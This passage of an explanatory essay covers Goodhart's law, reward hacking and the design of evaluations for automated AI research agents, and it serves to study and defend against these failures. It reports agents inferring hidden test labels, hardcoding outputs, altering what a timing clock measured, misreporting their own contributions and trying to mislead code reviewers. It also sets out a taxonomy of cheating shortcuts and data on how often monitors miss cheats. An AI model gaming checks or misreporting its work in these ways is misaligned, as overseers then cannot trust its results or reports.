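The transfer results give this claim some support. After five days, the agents had little room left to improve the chat score, so more ideas for raising it would have had little value. Nor could anyone tell from that score that the second-best method would harm performance on coding. Wen and colleagues recommend an evaluation that combines several datasets, which would have exposed this problem during the search. But they warn that new test data is not enough by itself. On math and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data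 also did well on test items meant to differ from the training data, presumably because those items shared the patterns.

The production result fits the claim less well. Anthropic already had a working evaluation there, and it showed that the method made no clear difference. The team lacked a method that worked on Sonnet 4, or a better way of adapting the one it had. Agents might have found one by hill-climbing directly on the production system, but each attempt would presumably have cost far more than a two-hour run on a small model. In that case, the obstacle was at least partly the cost of each evaluation and the difficulty of carrying out an idea.

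The claim also comes from a problem that Anthropic chose because it was unusually well suited to automation. In the shadow evaluations, which used a newer Claude model, agents still struggled to respond creatively when their experiments went wrong. For that kind of work, proposing and executing ideas is still a bottleneck, and so is evaluation.

Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, describes proposing research directions as the only meaningful human role in the study, and Anthropic later described it in much the same way. This undervalues the evaluation, for which people chose the models, balanced the labels, hid the answer key and disqualified the hacks. The agents without directions still almost tripled the human baseline, but they could not have improved at all without a score.

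Researchers may be able to build similar scores for other problems. Jan Leike, a coauthor of the study, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that where no metric exists, researchers could write a rubric (a list of grading criteria), let agents optimize for it, and refine it until it is hard to hack. The weak-to-strong study suggests this refinement could take a long time, since agents got around patches even when their work was scored against an answer key. A rubric has no answer key, so people would have to spot each exploit by reading the work. Leike also reports little progress on tasks that are both hard and fuzzy.

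Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of early-stage automation, in which people set the targets and judge whether a rising score still reflects what they care about. They expect agents to invent measures like PGR only at a later stage, when people would have to evaluate the measures as well as the results.

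## Why optimizing a proxy pulls it away from the goal

The agents in the weak-to-strong study kept finding ways to raise their score that had nothing to do with supervision. Economists and social scientists described this kind of problem decades before anyone built such agents. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon" them by people trying to use them for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with finding it independently.

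Campbell's claim is mostly about people who have a reason to cheat, while Goodhart's can hold even when nobody cheats. Both described tendencies, but the familiar slogan, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which dates from the 1990s, sounds like a law without exceptions.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

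The regressional kind comes from noise. If an agent tests 50 prompts on a small set of questions and keeps the one that scores highest, that prompt is probably both better and luckier than average.

The extremal kind occurs when optimization leads to cases where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Suppose longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model (a model that predicts which replies people prefer). The reward model learns that longer is better, and a chatbot optimized against it keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where that helps. Gao and colleagues had seen chatbots do this in other experiments.

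In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Informative answers may be better and longer, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a prompt change that raised a score called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

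The adversarial kind involves someone else with different aims. In the standard example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Anthropic's agents did something similar when they resubmitted altered predictions to work out the hidden test labels. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models.

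These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies. A larger test reduces noise, for example, but it does nothing about padding.

### The regressional case, worked out

Suppose that each candidate method has a true value G, and that its score is M = G + E, where E is an error independent of G. Suppose also that G and E are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One candidate scores 3. If its true value is g, its error must be 3 − g, so the relative likelihood of each g is:

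e^(−g²/2) × e^(−(3 − g)²/2) = e^(−2.25) × e^(−(g − 1.5)²)

The right-hand side describes a bell curve centered on 1.5, which is therefore the expected true value. On average, half of the score is luck. When the variances differ, the same algebra gives:

expected true value = score × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true values, a candidate scoring 3 has an expected value of 2.4.

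In this model, selecting harder for a high score always raises the expected true value. If true value and error have equal variances, a candidate scoring 6 has an expected true value of 3, twice that of a candidate scoring 3. The gap between score and expected true value also doubles, but the researcher still gets a better method. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional effects of this sort can't explain cases where true performance falls as the score rises.

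*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a researcher who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink them accordingly. Shrinking matters most when some scores are noisier than others. A method that scores 3 on a test with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5. A method that scores 2 on a test with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.6, so it is the better choice.

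### Why the tail of the error matters

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Heavy-tailed errors take extreme values much more often. Formally, the chance that a heavy-tailed error exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. The table compares the two kinds of error when true values are normal with a variance of 1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 3, and the heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

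| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed measure is the better guide at low scores, but above a score of about 3, a higher score means a worse candidate on average.

For example, a candidate that scores 10 could be a good one with a true value of 2.5 and an error of 7.5, or a mediocre one with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. True values of 2.5 are about 23 times as rare as true values of 0. If errors follow the normal curve, an error of 10 is about 1,500 times as rare as an error of 7.5, so the candidate is more likely to be the good one. If errors follow the heavy-tailed curve, an error of 10 is only three times as rare, so the candidate is more likely to be the mediocre one.

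*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. Suppose a researcher accepts only candidates that score above some threshold and keeps raising it. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true values' tail, the expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average for all candidates. *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that with such heavy-tailed errors, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

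Errors in agents' research may well have this shape. Most are modest and come from small samples, but a bug or a leaked answer key can give a useless method a nearly perfect score. If errors do have this shape, an extremely good result deserves more suspicion than a good one.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, they often penalize it for moving too far from its original behavior. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence by producing outputs with enormous rewards slightly more often than before.

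Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. When they scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chatbot with a reward model called Starling, the rewards looked roughly normal, which means the tails were light. If the errors were also independent of true quality, this would imply that more optimization is safe, yet experiments show true performance falling. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. In one example, the proxy is exact for good and bad candidates but has normally distributed errors for mediocre ones. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with large positive errors, even though the tail is light and the errors average zero.

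### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any measurement error, by leaving out something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that a person wants more of. They assume that the attributes compete for limited resources, that the proxy rewards only some of them, and that the agent optimizes the proxy as far as possible. If the optimization settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could still trade some of it for a higher score.

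Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The following starting point is invented, and no attribute can go below zero:

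| | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy gives good advice until the halfway point, and nothing about its value reveals when that point has passed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the final loss can be arbitrarily large if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and increasing any attribute must eventually add less benefit than is lost from the others. The second condition holds, for instance, when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or uses up more resources than the last.

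In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a human version of this problem, in which employees do several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. They assumed that employees dislike risk, that pay is a fixed wage plus bonuses proportional to noisy measures, and that more effort on one task makes effort on another harder. Under these assumptions, a bonus for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one. For example, teachers who are paid for test scores may teach less of what the tests don't cover. If the unmeasured task is essential, and employees will do some work without a bonus, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus.

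In Holmström and Milgrom's model, employees still do some unrewarded work, while the agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model places no value on anything outside the proxy. Agents built on language models probably fall between the two, since their training makes them follow many unstated wishes. Optimizing hard against a score could weaken that tendency.

Some evidence suggests that qualities a proxy omits suffer in practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in the grading rubrics it examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things a reply should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This drop is small, so the result is better evidence of neglect of the "avoid" criteria than of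 a damaging trade-off between the two.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe under any amount of optimization. They call an agent's way of choosing actions a policy, π, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for its expected reward under two reward functions, such as the true one and the proxy. The two are hackable if some pair of available policies satisfies:

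J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another improves one reward and worsens the other.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It gives no credit for some improvements, such as also cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

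The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen, every time, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy along with every slight adjustment to its probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on that set, and neither gives every policy the same value, then for all available policies:

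J₁(π) < J₁(π′) if and only if J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

A proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising it never lowers the true reward, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or uselessly ranks them all equally. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so each reward function is like a tilted plane over the space of policies. If two planes tilt in different directions, some change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

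If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true reward's ranking nor ranks all the policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, which excludes lists whose policies differ along only a single line. A researcher choosing among 50 fixed methods could in principle have such a proxy, but finding it would require knowing a lot about the true reward.

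The main theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but not that an agent will take it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical standard, under which reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under a baseline policy. By that standard, the recommendation system above is not reward hacking if optimization stops partway, but it is by the end.

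### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao and colleagues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the chatbot's replies.

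They used two methods: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the peak's distance and its height. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 replies, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A larger chatbot started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

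Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar rise and fall when a rubric supplied the reward. In a medical test that differed from the training data, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

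*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) proves that for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout or fall from the start.

The second concerns how much data the proxy needs, which Gao and colleagues could not describe with a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. If a developer trains the proxy on M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

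√(min(log M, K))

More optimization helps until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the best gain by only about 40% if the proportion were exact.

The formula fit well in experiments over that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, while a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The results therefore show that returns diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish between the two formulas. Both this study and the original treat a model's verdicts as the truth, so neither measures the further gap between what people approve of and what they really want.

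### Why proxies often work anyway

People often get what they wanted by optimizing a proxy. The best method in the weak-to-strong study, for instance, came from raising a score on chat data but also worked well on math. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts little harm under three conditions.

A proxy can still help if the agent optimizes it only weakly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy that covers the attributes people currently value most, relative to the resources they require, improves true utility near the starting point, provided the agent doesn't waste resources. People can then revise the proxy as their priorities change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, within its own model, that even a crude proxy can help an agent whose capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent causes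 catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A proxy that worked for last year's agent may therefore fail with a more capable one.

Another is small error, but only certain errors matter. A proxy that overrates everything by the same amount ranks all candidates correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes, and optimizing it does no harm. Errors at the top are much worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

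| Output | How often it occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy and true quality have a correlation of 0.88, which most researchers would consider excellent. Picking the highest-scoring output raises average quality from 0.74 with one output to 0.84 with four. With 100 outputs, however, C almost always appears and is picked, and average quality drops to 0.47. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) draws the same lesson for training chatbots, where the proxy's accuracy among the best replies matters most. A researcher who validates a score only on typical work has therefore not tested it on the high-scoring outputs that an agent will select.

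The third condition is that the proxy and the goal share causes, and the agent raises the proxy by acting on them. If a chatbot gives longer answers because it includes more useful information, quality rises along with length. Even then, the proxy can become less informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests whose scores are correlated partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. Once a teacher has trained that skill in every student, the remaining differences in score have other causes, and a high score on one test predicts less about the score on the other.

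## Anticipating trivial solutions and designing against them

A researcher who can't find a perfect proxy can still look for the easiest ways to exploit an imperfect one. These are often trivial solutions, which meet the objective as written but don't answer the intended question. Agents are good at finding them, so it makes sense to look for them before the run starts.

### Checks before a run

A simple procedure has six steps:

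1. Score a solution that does nothing.
2. Score a degenerate solution, which does one crude thing whatever the input.
3. Ask what the cheapest route to a high score would be.
4. Let an agent try the task for a short time.
5. Read its highest-scoring attempts.
6. Revise the objective or the environment, and repeat.

An agent that does nothing can outscore one that attempts the tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined τ-bench, which tests how well agents serve customers. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned only empty replies therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

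The flattery objective has a trivial solution too. If an agent only has to bring a model's endorsement rate closer to the human rate of 39%, it can write a prompt that makes the model endorse 39% of actions at random. The rates would match, but the advice would be useless. Comparing the model's endorsements with people's on each question would reveal the problem.

It also helps to score a solution known to be good, to check that the task is possible. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to create difficult benchmarks. An agent could make a benchmark look difficult by writing tasks that nobody can solve. The researchers therefore required each benchmark to include a reference solution, and ran it before testing any other agent. If the solution scored below 0.9 out of 1, the benchmark went back for repair.

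For the third step, a list of known shortcuts is a good place to start. Li and colleagues sorted those they had seen in agents' research into eight categories:

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Write result files that report a perfect score |
| Changing the grader | Make it keep the best random seed instead of the average |
| Using hidden labels | Add the test set to the training data |
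| Omission | Report the best checkpoint when the task asks for the final one |
| Substitution | Replace the required evaluation model with a smaller one |
| Skipping the work | Present saved predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Force predictions to match the test set's known mix of classes |
| Exploiting the measurement | Return dummy text during a speed test |

People will still miss some trivial solutions, as the weak-to-strong researchers did, so a pilot is worth the time. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave an agent 12 tasks straight from published scientific benchmarks. It severely gamed the evaluation on five of them, for example by reporting results on only a favorable part of the test set or by hardcoding the final outputs. Many of the original code repositories lacked fixed data splits or a clear definition of the metric,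 which made gaming easier.

The researchers then redesigned the environment. They hid the test data, had a separate agent do the scoring, and had a third agent audit each run. The auditors flagged nothing across 25 tasks and four kinds of agent. The auditors had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, so this is fairly good evidence that the redesign worked. But the final tasks were not identical to the pilot tasks, and catching known cases doesn't show how many unknown ones the auditors would miss.

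Asking agents not to cheat is much less reliable. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine learning tasks and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. By contrast, Li and colleagues found in early experiments that agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. The planted shortcuts may have been more tempting than those in ordinary tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that a benchmark shouldn't depend on agents declining an available shortcut, because the next agent may take it. It also recommends a new audit whenever the task, the scoring rule or the surrounding software changes.

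### The CIFAR speed trial

The 2026 contest in which Fable 5 introduced new ideas shows how much difference these checks can make. Agents had to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, as fast as possible on one chip. The record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five runs of 100 million tokens.

Fable beat the record by 22.0% according to the contest's own measurements. After the researchers removed changes that broke the spirit of the task and ran the best solution 200 times, the remaining gain was 7.6%. The two figures come from slightly different timing setups, so gaming may not explain the whole difference.

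| Change | Effect | Within the task's intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on smaller images at first, with other real speedups | 1.978 to 1.828 seconds | Yes |
| Prepare the training data before the clock starts | Would lower the time to 1.766 | No |
| Also select for faster machines | Would lower it further, to 1.726 | No |
| Wait 60 seconds for the chip to cool before timing | Saves about 0.009 seconds | No |

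The main legitimate idea was to train first on images of 24 by 24 pixels, then 28 by 28, and finally the full 32 by 32. Smaller images contain less information, so training needs a slightly longer schedule, but each early step takes much less compute. The technique was common in contests on larger images but absent from public work on this contest. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it.

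Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record, but starting from an older, slower solution, they gained about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. The researchers had lengthened that schedule so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%, so some of the gain only reversed their change. Both models also tried to change what the clock measured, though less persistently than Fable.

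Simple checks would have caught much of this. Submitting the unchanged starting code many times would have revealed the differences between machines, and listing everything that happened outside the timed section would have revealed that data preparation was not being timed. The researchers now count setup time in every entry's total and average results over many machines of one type.

Fable openly listed the data preparation among its main techniques and seems to have considered it fair. One sentence in the objective about when timing starts could have made clear whether it was allowed. The wait for the chip to cool had a different cause. Fable announced that its work was complete with half its tokens left, then proposed the wait after an automatic message told it to keep improving. Its other runs followed a similar pattern. Permission to stop would reduce the pressure to keep finding improvements,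 although some agents already stop too early.

The researchers also found that Fable did not describe its own results reliably. In one run, its final report credited Fable with features that were already in the starting code. Anyone reviewing the winning attempts therefore needs to read the code as well as the reports.

### Choosing measures for ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built in many safeguards from the start. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would make small open models behave better. Teams of five agents worked on one kind of misbehavior at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

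The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark. They checked that the labels were correct, that the responses showed the intended misbehavior rather than confusion about the task, and that the evaluation took no more than about half an hour. Each benchmark also had to differ in subject, data source, scoring or format from the others for the same failure, because otherwise several scores could measure the same narrow thing.

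They then matched each failure with a model that had room to improve. The untrained model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, because a score near the top leaves little to gain and a score near zero may reflect a missing ability rather than bad behavior.

Each failure had three to five measures. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with a harmful request, the attacks included a string of adversarial text, a role-play persona and a rewording of the request. A method that only taught the model to recognize one of these attacks would not do well on all of them.

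### Combining the scores

The evaluator scored each benchmark much like PGR, but with a perfect score as the ceiling:

share closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third. The arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or 0.6, which looks like a good result, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is 0.

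The geometric mean also directs effort toward the weakest benchmark. If the shares are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, raising the last to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean from 0.43 to 0.55. Raising one of the others from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.45. An arithmetic mean would rise by the same amount in both cases.

This strictness becomes a problem with many measures. In a further experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. One unchanged item would have reduced the whole score to zero, even if there had been little room to improve it. The researchers therefore used:

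score = (number of items improved / 10) × geometric mean of the improved items

A method that closes half the gap on one item and leaves the other nine unchanged scores 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. But this formula doesn't account for how much an item worsens, so the researchers added a separate rule against any significant decline.

### Hidden tests, frozen descriptions and code review

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which had to test the same cause of misbehavior in different material. For deception, the agents optimized against parts of MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. A test of whether a model lies when told to would have been a poor hidden benchmark, because a method that stops one kind of lie may not stop the other. The agents submitted trained models and received only total scores, and the operating system blocked them from reading the hidden data.

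Before training, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, motivation and data. The system froze this text before anyone saw a result, so the agent could not later invent a better reason for a lucky success. This resembles preregistration, but the paper covers the method more than the predicted effect size.

A monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, or training data written by the agent or by any larger model. A second monitor checked that the paper matched the code, and any later edit required new approval. The code monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Zhong and colleagues reduced this risk by re-auditing half of their runs with three different agents.

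The last test was Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test over several turns. A judge model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues had not used Petri to choose anything in the main experiments, but they had used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so that benchmark was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen one.

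### How well the methods worked

The agents found methods that improved the score for all ten failures:

| Failure | Behavior the study tried to reduce | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
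| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
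| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods did better in almost all the Petri audits and kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These results are much stronger evidence than the scores in the table, because each of those scores is the best of many attempts.

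However, the highest scores may not have brought much extra safety. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the ranking for each of two failures. For prompt injection, the untrained model had a harm rating of 8.7, a middle-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. For deception, the corresponding ratings were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. Overoptimization could produce this pattern, but so could a limit on how safe such small models can become, and eight methods are too few to tell.

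The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. After the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours, their best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 attempts and saw their score on each benchmark. This was a large advantage because the overall score is a geometric mean, so an otherwise good idea scores zero if it leaves one benchmark unimproved. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero.

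Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure is the average of the best results from several runs, while the second is the average result of six single ideas. When the summary compares the best agent result with the best human result, the agents' method is only 20% ahead.

Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, different starting directions seemed to help. In a separate test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea. The agents explored more widely at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. This evidence is stronger than the earlier comparison of two teams, though it comes from different problems and a newer model.

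In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production training, but the comparison is misleading because production training has to cover far more than ten failures. The agent also optimized directly against Petri in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

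### What happens with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether they needed several measures by having one team work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two benchmarks in the usual set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%.

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark. A researcher relying on that test alone would have concluded that the method worked generally. Hidden tests therefore need variety for the same reason visible ones do.

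In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. All three improved their own scores, but on average their winning methods hardly changed scores on the benchmarks they had not optimized for.

### Gates and what they miss

The easiest way to stop a model from helping with harmful requests is to make it refuse nearly everything. Chen and colleagues expected this and used a gate, a check that can reject a method regardless of its score. In the jailbreak experiment with HarmBench, methods that failed the gate for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%.

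The experiments on ten failures at once needed more gates. A model that produces gibberish looks harmless to a judge, so one gate measured coherence. Another rejected models that showed more awareness of being tested, since they might behave well only during tests.

The main experiments also had a capability gate, made up of 300 general knowledge questions, 200 math problems and 200 instruction-following tests. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the untrained model's. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them, yet every winning method passed. With so few questions, the gate could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

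The overlap rule made the gate weaker than it had to be. If both scores have a standard error of *s*, their intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by 2 × 1.96*s*, or 3.9*s*. In a direct test of the difference, the threshold is only 1.96 × √2 × *s*, or 2.8*s*. Using this test would have lowered the detectable drop to about 8 or 9 points and probably rejected the winning methods in those five runs. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would be even more sensitive.

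Looking at the ten runs together also reveals more than checking each separately. Scores fell in all ten, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if training had no effect and scores were equally likely to rise or fall. Some runs share a starting model, so they are not fully independent, but a real decline is still by far the most likely explanation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic is less careful in its summary, writing that the methods improved behavior "without degrading capabilities".

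A better gate would set a maximum acceptable loss and pass a method only if the results rule out a larger one. Checking this for every attempt would take too many questions, so a practical compromise is to use a small test during the search and a much larger one for the finalists.

### Finding cheats in long logs

After the main runs, a monitor read the agents' logs and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for attempted cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the code reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 methods was among those reported.

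The true number could be higher. Li and colleagues' HackBench, released in October 2026, tests whether models can find the exact commands with which an agent cheated. It contains 169 logs from 13 machine learning tasks. The cheating occurred naturally in 41 of the logs, and a model inserted it into the other 128, changing later output to match. The median log has 264 commands, and the median number of cheating commands is one.

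Precision is the share of flagged commands that really were cheating, and recall is the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues calculated all three for each log and then averaged them:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
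| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

On HackBench, Opus 4.8, which reviewed the flagged logs in the ten-failures study, found little more than half of the cheating commands on average. This doesn't mean the study missed half of its cheaters, because deciding whether a log contains any cheating is easier than finding every command involved, and the study's monitor read logs in pieces. HackBench has no logs without cheating, so it can't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an honest agent. Some of the tested models also helped choose or check the examples, which may have favored cheats that those models could recognize.

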